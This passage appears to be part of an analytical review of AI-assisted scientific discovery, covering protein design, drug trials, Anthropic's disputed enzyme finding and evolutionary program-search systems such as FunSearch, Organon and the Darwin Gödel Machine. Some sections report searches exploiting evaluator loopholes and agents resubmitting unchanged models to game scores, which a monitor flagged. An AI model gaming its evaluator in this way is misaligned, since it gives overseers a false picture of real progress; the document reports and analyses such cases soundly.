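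A secondary result was more encouraging. In the 18 patients on the highest daily dose, the volume of air they could forcefully breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while in the 17 on the placebo it fell by 20. The difference is 118 millilitres, give or take about 130 by a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, so chance could still explain it.

People could easily say they wanted a drug that helps patients breathe without harming them, but reliably measuring whether a drug does this would take more patients and a longer trial.

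### Protein binders

Some biological designs are much quicker to test. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, often as a first step towards a drug, and automated instruments can measure how tightly it holds on. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude models designed successful binders for 14 of 15 targets. The figures come from Anthropic, though two outside laboratories tested the designs. One of the laboratories, Adaptyv Bio, identifies the models as Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8.

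For a target called RBX1, Anthropic compared Claude's best design with the winner of an earlier open design competition. SelectScience's *Carterra enables Anthropic's autonomous AI Protein Design Study* gives a figure of 3.9 nanomolar for Claude's design and 45 for the winner, measured on the same chip under identical conditions. Lower is better, because these numbers are the concentrations at which half of the target molecules have a binder attached. At a concentration c, the share is

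$$\frac{c}{c+K}$$

where K is the measured figure. At 10 nanomolar, Claude's binder would occupy about 72 per cent of the target and the competition winner about 18 per cent.

Direct measurements show a clear improvement on earlier expert work, though the account comes from the company that makes the instrument. The improvement is also in only one property. A useful drug must also reach its target in the body, avoid binding to other proteins and have a helpful effect there.

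### Language models in the laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a closed loop in which GPT-5 chose mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and about 36,000 reactions, the companies reported a cost per gram of protein 40 per cent below the previous best.

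If the companies' figures hold up, that is a gain over published practice, but only for one test protein. The number of experiments is closer to the thousands of samples AlphaEvolve uses than to the number in a typical laboratory project. The loop was feasible because each reaction was small and cheap and the laboratory could run many at once.

Google's AI Co-Scientist, announced in 2025, works earlier in the process. Several copies of a language model propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them through pairwise comparisons. The ranking is a proxy evaluator, because argument alone cannot establish whether a hypothesis about cells is true.

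A laboratory at Stanford University asked the system for ways to treat liver scarring and tested the suggestions on small clumps of human liver tissue. Drugs aimed at two of the system's three suggested targets reduced the scarring, while neither of the laboratory's own two targets yielded a useful drug. This is one of the few direct comparisons with an expert, but it covers only five targets. If the system and the expert were equally good at choosing, both successes would still fall among the system's three suggestions 30 per cent of the time.

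In its best-known test, AI Co-Scientist was asked how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria, a question José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had studied for about ten years. Within two days, the system ranked their unpublished answer first, that the DNA uses tails taken from a variety of viruses. The group had already done the experiments, so the system needed none of its own. But the system also had the group's 2023 paper on how this DNA takes viral tails. Going from that paper to the answer is still a useful step, though a much shorter one than ten years of work.

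### Anthropic's enzyme claim

Prior work is also the main issue in a dispute over enzymes. Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude made the discovery with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system, now the basis of gene editing, that biologists first noticed as an odd pattern of repeated DNA.

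In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a search for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They explain that ordinary software for searching gene databases sorts sequences by features people specify beforehand, so it misses sequences that are unusual in other ways. Experts can spot these sequences, but they cannot read billions of them. The researchers wanted to find out whether language models could look for unusual sequences at that scale.

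Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* describes how researchers gave Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases and asked it to look for interesting new ones. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 of these enzymes. They examined about 3,500 more closely and narrowed these down to 20. An agent noticed a long series of regularly spaced repeats beside one of the genes. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

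People did all the laboratory work. Their first experiments indicate that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs, but nobody knows what the system does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the geneticist Aaron Engelhart called the results interesting but said they do not demonstrate gene editing.

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he first came across them in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent application that includes them. His group had not published its findings, but it had used Claude for writing and coding, and he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about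 the enzymes. Anthropic's agents also used the 2022 dataset that his group had analysed a year earlier.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication. It described Claude's key contribution as identifying the RNA array and a partner protein. Mestre says his group had identified both more than a year earlier. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, he said he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the word "autonomous" suggests.

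Yoon and colleagues report that the search transcripts show Claude finding the family by reading the DNA directly, and that some of the model's internal signals respond to repeated sequences. This makes it plausible that an agent noticed the pattern for itself, but a model that had already learned about the enzymes could also have reacted to the repeats. Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts. Running the same search with a model trained before Mestre shared his drafts would be a better test of whether earlier exposure helped.

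Even on Anthropic's account, the discovery did not go beyond what experts had achieved. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer who knew of Mestre's work, told the New York Times that many people in the field were aware of these systems. If the agents did find them independently, it is impressive that they matched specialists after searching for only 21 hours.

### The objective or the experiment

The table compares these projects with expert practice and shows what held each one back.

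| Project | Physical tests | Comparison with experts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool's robot chemist | 688 experiments | None beyond its own starting mixtures | People chose the ingredients |
| A-Lab | About 357 experiments | No compound clearly new to science | What counted as success, and how software checked it |
| Halicin | 99 top-ranked compounds in the first round | An antibiotic use that experts had missed | Testing in people |
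| Generated antibiotics | 24 compounds | None | Making the compounds |
| Rentosertib | 71 patients | None; the trial used a placebo | Size and length of the trial |
| RBX1 binder | Many designs on one chip | Held its target about 12 times as tightly as a competition winner | The test covers binding only |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | About 36,000 reactions | 40 per cent cheaper than the previous best | One test protein |
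| Anthropic's enzymes | First tests of the RNAs | Matched unpublished work, according to Mestre | Finding out what the system does |

The RBX1 binder and the cheaper protein mixture have the best claim to beating expert practice. In both projects, people could state the objective as a single number and measure it quickly. This fits the view that success depends on easy checking. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* similarly says that most recent AI discoveries have come where verification is relatively fast. Halicin also went beyond what experts had noticed, after a first round of tests that took days instead of years.

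In drug development, experiments were the main limit. A system that chose its own goals would still have to wait for chemists to make a molecule and for patients to respond to it.

The materials projects also had a problem with their objective. Stability at absolute zero did not reliably predict what would form in a furnace, and "new to the platform" was a poor definition of discovery. A faster A-Lab with the same objective would only have made known or disordered compounds more quickly. But people found both faults and can correct them by changing the objective, so the failures are weak evidence that the system needed to set its own.

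The enzyme search comes closest to giving a system that freedom, because Anthropic's scientists asked for "interesting" examples and let the agents judge which ones qualified. The agents could make that judgement in hours, but finding out whether the enzymes are important still takes experiments, because it depends on what they do in a virus.

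## Whether rewarding novelty improves a search with a fixed goal

Researchers can't tell how much the agents' freedom to look for something interesting contributed to a discovery such as the enzyme system unless they run the same search without that freedom. Several groups have made such comparisons for program search. They keep the task and the evaluator the same, then add or remove a mechanism that favours variety, or give the system more control over how it searches.

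### Variety inside a fixed search

FunSearch's islands preserve variety among programs, but a program never scores higher for being different. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested whether the islands help by running the search with only one island. The task was to find the symmetric admissible set of 3,003 strings behind one of FunSearch's bounds on cap sets. The table includes the other versions they tried.

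| Version of FunSearch | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of several | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution, only the starting prompt | 0 of 5 |
| No fixed skeleton | 0 of 5 |

The result only slightly favours using several islands. If the number of islands made no difference, both successes would still come from the complete version 22 per cent of the time. The complete version also found larger sets on average, though the single-island version produced large ones too and kept some variety by grouping its programs into clusters. Removing the skeleton or the evolution worsened the results much more than using a single island did.

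*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an open-source system from the company Sakana AI that guards against repetition more directly. Before testing a new program, the system turns the code into a list of numbers and compares it with those of the other programs on the same island. If the similarity exceeds 0.95, one version of the system rejects the program, and another asks a language model whether the difference matters. The test problem was to pack 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Rejecting near-duplicates improved the results substantially, and consulting the language model added little.

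Rewarding novelty probably works by reducing the number of evaluations a search needs. A near-copy of an earlier candidate usually earns nearly the same score, so testing it reveals little. ShinkaEvolve needed only 150 evaluations to beat AlphaEvolve's packing, though the improvement was less than 0.005 per cent.

ShinkaEvolve also favours programs that it has rarely built on. It chooses program i with a probability proportional to

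$$w_i = \sigma\big(\lambda(F_i - m)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{1+N_i}, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here Fᵢ is the program's score, m is the median score, Nᵢ is the number of programs already derived from it (its offspring), and λ sets how much the score matters. With λ at 10, a program that scores 0.1 above the median and has nine offspring gets a weight of 0.073. A program at the median with no offspring gets 0.5, so the search is about seven times as likely to build on the lower-scoring program. Always building on the best program worked well at first, but the results soon stopped improving, while the weighted choice kept making progress. Ignoring the scores and always starting from the initial program worked worst.

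Lange and colleagues plot these comparisons as curves but don't report the number of runs, so it is hard to know how much luck contributed. They also found that a mixture of language models beat a single one. But the single model was the small GPT-5-nano, while the mixture in their main run included larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4, so the gain may have come from ability rather than variety. Georgiev and colleagues found that adding cheaper, weaker models to the mix in AlphaEvolve sometimes helped. Variety is a more plausible explanation here, because weaker models are unlikely to have helped by making better suggestions, though cheaper calls also allow more attempts for the same money.

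Mechanisms that promote variety do not always help. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Gupta and colleagues of 30 fixed search strategies with equal budgets. None reliably beat a simple baseline across models and problems, and the full version of OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve, came last.

### Agents that direct the search

If no fixed strategy is best in every case, a system might do better by choosing its strategy during the search. AgentDiscover leaves that choice to a coding agent, a language model that can write and run code. People set the task, the scoring rule and the budget. The agent decides which earlier programs to revisit, tries out ideas in its own workspace and submits candidates. A separate server scores them, so the agent cannot alter the evaluator.

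One task was to speed up a small program on a simulated processor. The table shows the fewest processor cycles each system reached when all spent the same amount on the same model, Claude Opus 5. EvoX revises some of its search rules during a run, and CORAL, like AgentDiscover, lets agents run the search.

| System | After 25 dollars | After 50 dollars | After 100 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | 1,016 | 976 | 960 |
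| EvoX | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,098 |
| CORAL | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,148 |
| OpenEvolve | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,174 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 1,344 | 1,218 | 1,187 |

AgentDiscover did better with 25 dollars than any other system did with 100. The agents' control over the search can't fully explain this, because CORAL's agents also had it and did worse than EvoX. On five past programming contests, again with equal spending, the two agent-run systems, AgentDiscover and CORAL, beat EvoX and OpenEvolve every time, and AgentDiscover's programs would have won all five. AgentDiscover also lowered the upper bound on the constant C from AlphaEvolve's 1.5032 to 1.50274. CORAL reached 1.50282 for the same cost.

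Each of these figures comes from a single run. AgentDiscover's agent could test ideas before submitting them, which may explain part of its lead over systems whose models only propose programs. Farahbakhsh and colleagues have not analysed which strategies the agents used, so it is unclear whether the agents favoured novelty.

Two smaller experiments had repeated runs. In one, the researchers copied each of five searches at three points. In every copy, a second agent reviewed the search so far and wrote advice for the next session. With the advice, the search beat its previous best within two candidates in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent without it. After two more rounds, the best score was higher with the advice in 10 of the 15 comparisons, the same in 2 and lower in 3. However, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the advice, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the searches, so the gain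 may have come from the stronger model's knowledge.

The other experiment compared one agent with four that shared a database, using five runs of each. The four found good solutions sooner but showed no clear advantage when both setups spent the same amount of money. This gives little support to the idea that adding agents makes a search more efficient, although agents that read the same records may explore in similar ways.

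Stronger searches can also find more of an evaluator's mistakes. On a signal-processing task, AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL fell from 0.103 to 0.016 points after the researchers corrected an evaluator that had given high scores to programs that did not solve the problem.

### Agents that rewrite their search rules

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from Huawei that can rewrite its own search rules between batches of attempts. It can change how it chooses programs to build on, which ones it keeps, and what tools and memory it uses. The official evaluator and the limit of 100 attempts per task stay fixed. The table compares Organon with three other systems that used the same language model and the same limit.

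| Task | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | EvoX | Organon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten programming contests, average performance | 1,922.6 | 2,007.7 | 2,056.3 | 2,478.6 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63019 | 2.63598 | 2.63599 | 2.63531 |
| Spreading 11 points in a triangle (higher is better) | 0.036530 | 0.036530 | 0.036530 | 0.036504 |
| Third autocorrelation problem (lower is better) | 1.45665 | 1.45756 | 1.45708 | 1.45628 |

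Organon had the best result in all ten contests, and its average was 20.5 per cent above EvoX's. Two contests accounted for more than half of that lead. On the two geometric problems it was slightly behind, perhaps because even an agent that can revise its search can get stuck on arrangements that are already good. The limit counts only attempts at writing a program, not the agent's work on analysing and revising its search.

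In the contest where Organon gained most, the agent noticed that redesigning a program had led to large improvements only when the program was short, below about 27 kilobytes. Its rule of keeping the highest scorers had discarded these short programs, so it changed the rule to keep the best short program as well. The agent had worked out for itself that lower-scoring programs were worth keeping for the higher scores they could lead to, which is close to Lehman and Stanley's stepping-stone argument.

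Ahmed and colleagues ran each of their 21 tasks once and did not measure how much this change contributed. They say repeated runs and controlled ablations are still needed. They report that on 14 tasks, at least 70 per cent of the improvement came after the agent first revised its rules. This is weak evidence, because the first revision typically came after only four of the 100 attempts.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

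*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code, including the code it uses to make further edits. Each working version goes into an archive with its score on a set of programming tasks. The system tends to build on high-scoring versions with few offspring, a rule that inspired the one used in ShinkaEvolve. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The system could not change the benchmark, the underlying language model or the rules for using the archive.

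The full system outperformed a version without the archive on both SWE-bench and a second benchmark. Zhang and colleagues credit open-ended exploration, but without the archive, the system always built on its latest working version, even if an earlier one had scored higher. The comparison therefore shows that losing good versions is harmful. Testing whether keeping weaker but different versions helps would require a baseline that always builds on the best version so far. *Hyperagents* (2026), which describes a successor, uses the same kind of baseline, in which each new agent replaces the one before it.

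The ancestry of the best agent is more informative. Two of its ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have abandoned that path. Noise may explain part of these drops, because the researchers scored most versions on at most 60 tasks. With 60 tasks, the standard error for an agent that solves 40 per cent of them is about 6 percentage points. Each run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, so checking whether the pattern recurs would be slow.

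### Evaluators that change during the search

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets some of the evaluators change as well. The system divides the search into periods. During each period, a fixed evaluator, itself an AI agent, grades the other agents' work while the system develops possible replacements for it. At the end of the period, a replacement takes over only if it performs better on examples that people or tests have already judged. The system then deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator.

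Let Q(e) be evaluator e's true score on those examples. If the system estimates every Q to within η, the new evaluator satisfies

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta$$

Any one replacement can therefore make the evaluators only slightly worse by this measure. The table compares the system with a similar one whose evaluators stayed fixed.

| Task | Fixed evaluators | Changing evaluators | What anchored the evaluators |
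|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long software tasks | 75.0% solved | 82.1% solved | Accepted and rejected code changes |
| Polyglot, shorter coding tasks | 69.9% solved | 71.7% solved | Accepted and rejected code changes |
| Writing research papers | 21.8% accepted by AI reviewers | 38.8% accepted | Accept and reject decisions on papers |
| Writing Olympiad proofs | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7, after about four times as much search | Human grades |

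In both coding tasks, the benchmark's own tests also remained part of the score.

The DeepSWE result could plausibly be due to chance. The reported percentages all match whole numbers out of 112, and if that is the number of scored attempts, the gap is 92 successes against 84. The gain on papers is larger. Average acceptance still rises from 26 to 42 per cent when the panel member that the system itself developed is excluded. But every judge on the panel was an AI system, so the papers may have become more acceptable to such judges without becoming better research.

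The researchers also searched for rewards that teach a simulated robot to move. In five searches, they changed the practice task instead of the evaluator, by adding a growing obstacle to the robot's path. In another five, they kept the task the same. All five searches with the growing obstacle produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of the five with the unchanged task. As with FunSearch's islands, a split this favourable would occur by chance 22 per cent of the time.

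Cao and Yang want a system that revises its own standards and checks them against something it cannot rewrite. Iacob and colleagues come closer to this than the other groups. However, the check also limits which standards the system can learn. An automated reviewer that recognised the importance of a kind of paper before human reviewers did would score lower for disagreeing with them.

The researchers made one exception to this rule. After a replacement, they also rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the old one had accepted. The fixed system's reviewer had accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. The extra reward, an objective that people also chose, produced a reviewer that accepted both at similar rates but agreed with the human decisions less often than the fixed system's reviewer did.

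### Novelty as a means and as a goal

All these systems evaluate the final result by a standard that people set. Organon, for example, returns the highest-scoring program it has tried, however unusual the others were. Variety affects which programs it tries, but does not count as success. If novelty were the goal, a new kind of program would be a success even if it never led to a higher score.

The 2011 maze experiment came closer to this, but Lehman and Stanley still judged each run by whether a robot reached the goal they had chosen. Their results and Organon's changed selection rule support keeping candidates that a simple ranking by score would discard. This is compatible with the view that a fixed objective is enough, since Silver and colleagues allow an agent to pursue other rewards if they serve the designer's goal.

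A system that chose its own goals would be harder to test fairly, because it would probably lose to a dedicated search on a score that people had fixed and win on a measure of novelty. Lange and colleagues leave such systems to future work, and Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agent. Researchers could compare such a system with a fixed-objective search by giving both the same budget and asking experts to judge the results without knowing which system produced them. People would still supply the standard, but only after the search had ended, so neither system could optimise for it.

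## What humans supplied to these discoveries

People did more in these projects than define success. They chose the questions, wrote and repaired the scoring rules, and often gave hints about where to look. Someone who thinks discovery requires self-directed novelty can therefore accept every result and still argue that people did the self-directed part.

### Ellenberg's symmetry

According to Davis, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed the symmetry in FunSearch's program. Ellenberg was a co-author of the FunSearch paper and one of the leading experts on cap sets. In 2017 he and Dion Gijswijt had proved the upper bound of 2.756 on the growth rate γ. Someone without his background might have read the same few lines of code and missed the symmetry.

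Davis considers this exchange the most interesting part of the project and gives Ellenberg "99.99% of the credit" for it. He points out that FunSearch never identified the problem to its language model, so even a model with superhuman mathematical ability could not have used that ability.

His figure is reasonable if credit means understanding, since FunSearch could not recognise the symmetry or work out what followed from it. It is harder to defend if credit means how much of the gain in the lower bound depended on each of them. Most of the gain would disappear without Ellenberg, but probably all of it would disappear without FunSearch, because Ellenberg would have had no program to read.

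Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that symmetric solutions are rare but that FunSearch was biased toward them. They attribute this bias to its tendency to produce short descriptions and to similar regularities in the human code that language models learn from.

Davis thought it impossible to predict whether such an exchange would happen again, since several earlier AI successes in mathematics had no follow-up. It has since happened at least twice with AlphaEvolve. One of its constructions led to Terence Tao's paper on Nikodym sets, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that another, for the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, inspired a second paper by Tao. In both cases, as with FunSearch, an expert had to recognize how the construction could be used.

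### What a hint can change

Georgiev and colleagues tested how a hint affected AlphaEvolve's search for small Nikodym sets in two dimensions, where each coordinate can take q values. Without the hint, AlphaEvolve's sets left out only around q log q points, while a known set leaves out about q^(3/2). The researchers repeated the experiment and gave AlphaEvolve the formula for the known set's size, telling it only that this size was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out cq^(3/2) points for a small constant c, and eventually found several different constructions that matched the known one.

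For q = 10,201, the square of 101, q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million and q log q is about 94,000. If we ignore the constants, the hint eventually let AlphaEvolve leave out about 11 times as many points.

The hint gave a target but no method. The target may have kept the language model from refining an inadequate design, or the formula may have helped it retrieve the published construction, if that was in its training data. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers could give the hint only because mathematicians already knew the answer. On an open problem, a user would have to guess the target, and the experiment doesn't show whether a wrong guess would help or hurt.

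The researchers also gave AlphaEvolve a more detailed hint, with clues from a paper that contains a complicated construction. After a few hundred rounds, AlphaEvolve reproduced the construction and slightly improved it for small primes.

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem, and that their own prompts improved with practice. They give no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. They explain that AlphaEvolve uses the advice in its prompt as fully as it can but keeps to the gist. If so, an expert's advice largely determines which idea the search develops.

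Researchers also found that withholding information could help. When they wanted a program that worked at every size, they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small sizes, which seemed to encourage more general ideas.

### Repairing the evaluator

AlphaEvolve optimises whatever the evaluator measures (*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, 2026), so it sometimes found ways to score well without solving the problem. This could happen, for example, when an evaluator checked a condition only at sample points but the condition had to hold everywhere. People then had to notice the loophole, tighten the check and run the search again.

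A score can be accurate and still guide a search badly. One of the 67 problems asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. Counting the touching cylinders would measure success correctly, but it would give the same score to an arrangement that nearly works and one that is far from working. Georgiev and colleagues instead used the distances between the cylinders, which made the search faster and more successful.

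Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, describes similar work on three problems. He ran about ten searches on each, lasting from a few hours to two days, and found that several short runs were essential for closing loopholes and improving the scores. One danger was that a program might succeed only because of how he had labelled a test case, such as the points of a graph. He therefore relabelled each case at random several times and typically kept the worst score, or one close to it:

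$$\text{score}(x) = \min_{1\le t\le S}\ \text{score}(\sigma_t(x))$$

Here σₜ is one of S random relabellings of the test case x. To write this rule, someone has to know the mathematical fact that the labels make no difference to the problem. Another problem asks for a way to rearrange sets of vectors into a grid. Complete solutions to it were so rare that Bérczi added points for partial progress.

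He observes that rewriting the candidate program changes only the search strategy, while rewriting the evaluator "changes the meaning of the experiment". Writing the objective is therefore part of the discovery. Mathematicians seldom state every condition they expect an answer to meet, and a search can expose a missing condition by violating it. Closing such a loophole often just adds a requirement that people had in mind from the start. Rewarding partial progress contributes more than closing a loophole, because someone has to judge which incomplete attempts are worth building on. People made that judgement in these projects, and Lehman and Stanley would call it a judgement about stepping stones.

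*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months, or about 200 each. It concludes that users typically can't describe their objective fully at first, so they work it out by experimenting. In the study of 67 problems, preparation took only a few hours per problem, but most of those problems already came with a number to improve, and the four mathematicians had learned from experience how to set up a search.

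AI tools helped people with some of this work. In the interface that the 11 mathematicians used, a language model drafted the evaluator from a plain-language description, and another AI agent looked for known kinds of loopholes before the search began. Bérczi also used AI tools to write evaluators. The drafts sometimes contained mistakes, and people still had to decide whether an evaluator measured what they wanted.

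### Within reach of current mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were "already within reach of current mathematics". Nobody had found them because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes so much time and effort. Georgiev and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to problems that need a deep new insight. They suggest that mathematicians could use AlphaEvolve to gauge difficulty, labelling a problem "AlphaEvolve-hard" if the system fails to solve it.

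Their verdict deserves some weight because they studied the failures as well as the successes. But they reached it in hindsight, and it is easy to say that a combination of standard ideas was within reach once it has worked. A better test would be to have experts predict, before AlphaEvolve attempts a set of open problems, which ones need a new idea. The verdict also doesn't cover the general reasoning models that have since proved some of Erdős's conjectures.

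If the verdict is right, people supplied the questions and most of the ideas, and AlphaEvolve combined the ideas. That is still a real contribution, since experts who knew the same ideas had not found that combination.

### Inherited questions

Mathematicians also inherit many of their questions. Tao once called the problem of finding the best bounds for cap sets "perhaps my favourite open question". Davis notes that Ellenberg and Gijswijt's proof settled the main question Tao had raised, but the proof is still their work.

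The lower bound that FunSearch beat is an even closer comparison. Tyrrell set that record in 2022 by working on an old question within the existing framework of admissible sets. He relied on a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues still credit the bound to Tyrrell. If FunSearch's bound didn't count as a discovery because the question was inherited and the score was ready-made, Tyrrell's wouldn't count either.

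Unlike FunSearch, Tyrrell could have dropped the problem for a more interesting one. A person can make a discovery by answering a question someone else invented, but if no person or machine invented new questions, the inherited ones would eventually run out.

### AI research with and without a measure

Research on AI itself gives some idea of what happens when people supply less. Two studies from the summer of 2026 used agents built on the same language model, Claude Opus 4.8. People supplied a problem and a measure of success in one study, and only a question in the other.

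Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents had to find training methods that reduced each fault. People chose three to five benchmarks for every fault, and the score on benchmark b was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

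$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean across the benchmarks. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 80 per cent of one gap and 20 per cent of the other would score 40 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent an ordinary average would give. A method that failed to improve any one of the benchmarks would score zero, even if it improved the others. The agents trained small models for about 30 minutes at a time and had up to 48 hours to improve their methods. They reduced all ten faults, and the top method for each also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

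For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers proposed their own ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for each one. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The ideas suggested methods, which the agents could already find in published papers, whereas the Nikodym hint had revealed how good an answer could be. Most of the methods the agents tried were familiar. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of them trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on earlier work.

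In two extra runs, the agents could use a method only if a language model judged it sufficiently new. The benchmark scores were as good as before or better. In a broader test of behaviour, however, the newer method was much better at reducing power-seeking but worse at reducing sycophancy.

These agents also looked for weaknesses in their evaluator. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. The reported results include none of the flagged methods.

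Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was given before. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on its language model. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed technical faults and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

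The agents' main weakness was their judgement. They started with ideas much like the authors' own, then dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later criticised, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

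| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people supplied | Ten faults, with benchmarks for each | Two research questions |
| Feedback during the work | A numerical score for each method | Reviews of drafts by AI systems |
| Attempts | About 150 scored methods per fault | One final paper per question |
| Standard of success | Improvement over the original model | Acceptance at a leading conference |
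| Result | Agents reduced all ten faults | Authors rejected both papers |

The contrast fits the view that these systems most need a quick and clear measure, since the agents managed the engineering in both studies. It does not prove that the measure caused the difference in results, because the standards of success differed so much. The authors who graded the papers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample. A cleaner test would set the same task for all agents but give some a score and others only the question. The question about tabular data would suit this test because researchers could score each detector on hidden datasets.

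People wrote the questions in both studies, so the contrast also provides no direct evidence about whether AI can find a worthwhile question. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had trouble recognising whether they had adequately answered a question someone else had chosen, and choosing a good question probably takes at least as much judgement.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour within the company. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, but added that "people still set our research priorities". High-level planning made up a tiny share of what its agents wrote. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

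These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they describe how the company uses its agents, not what the agents could do if they chose their own projects. A company might leave such decisions to people for safety, or because computing is expensive, even if its agents could make them reasonably well.
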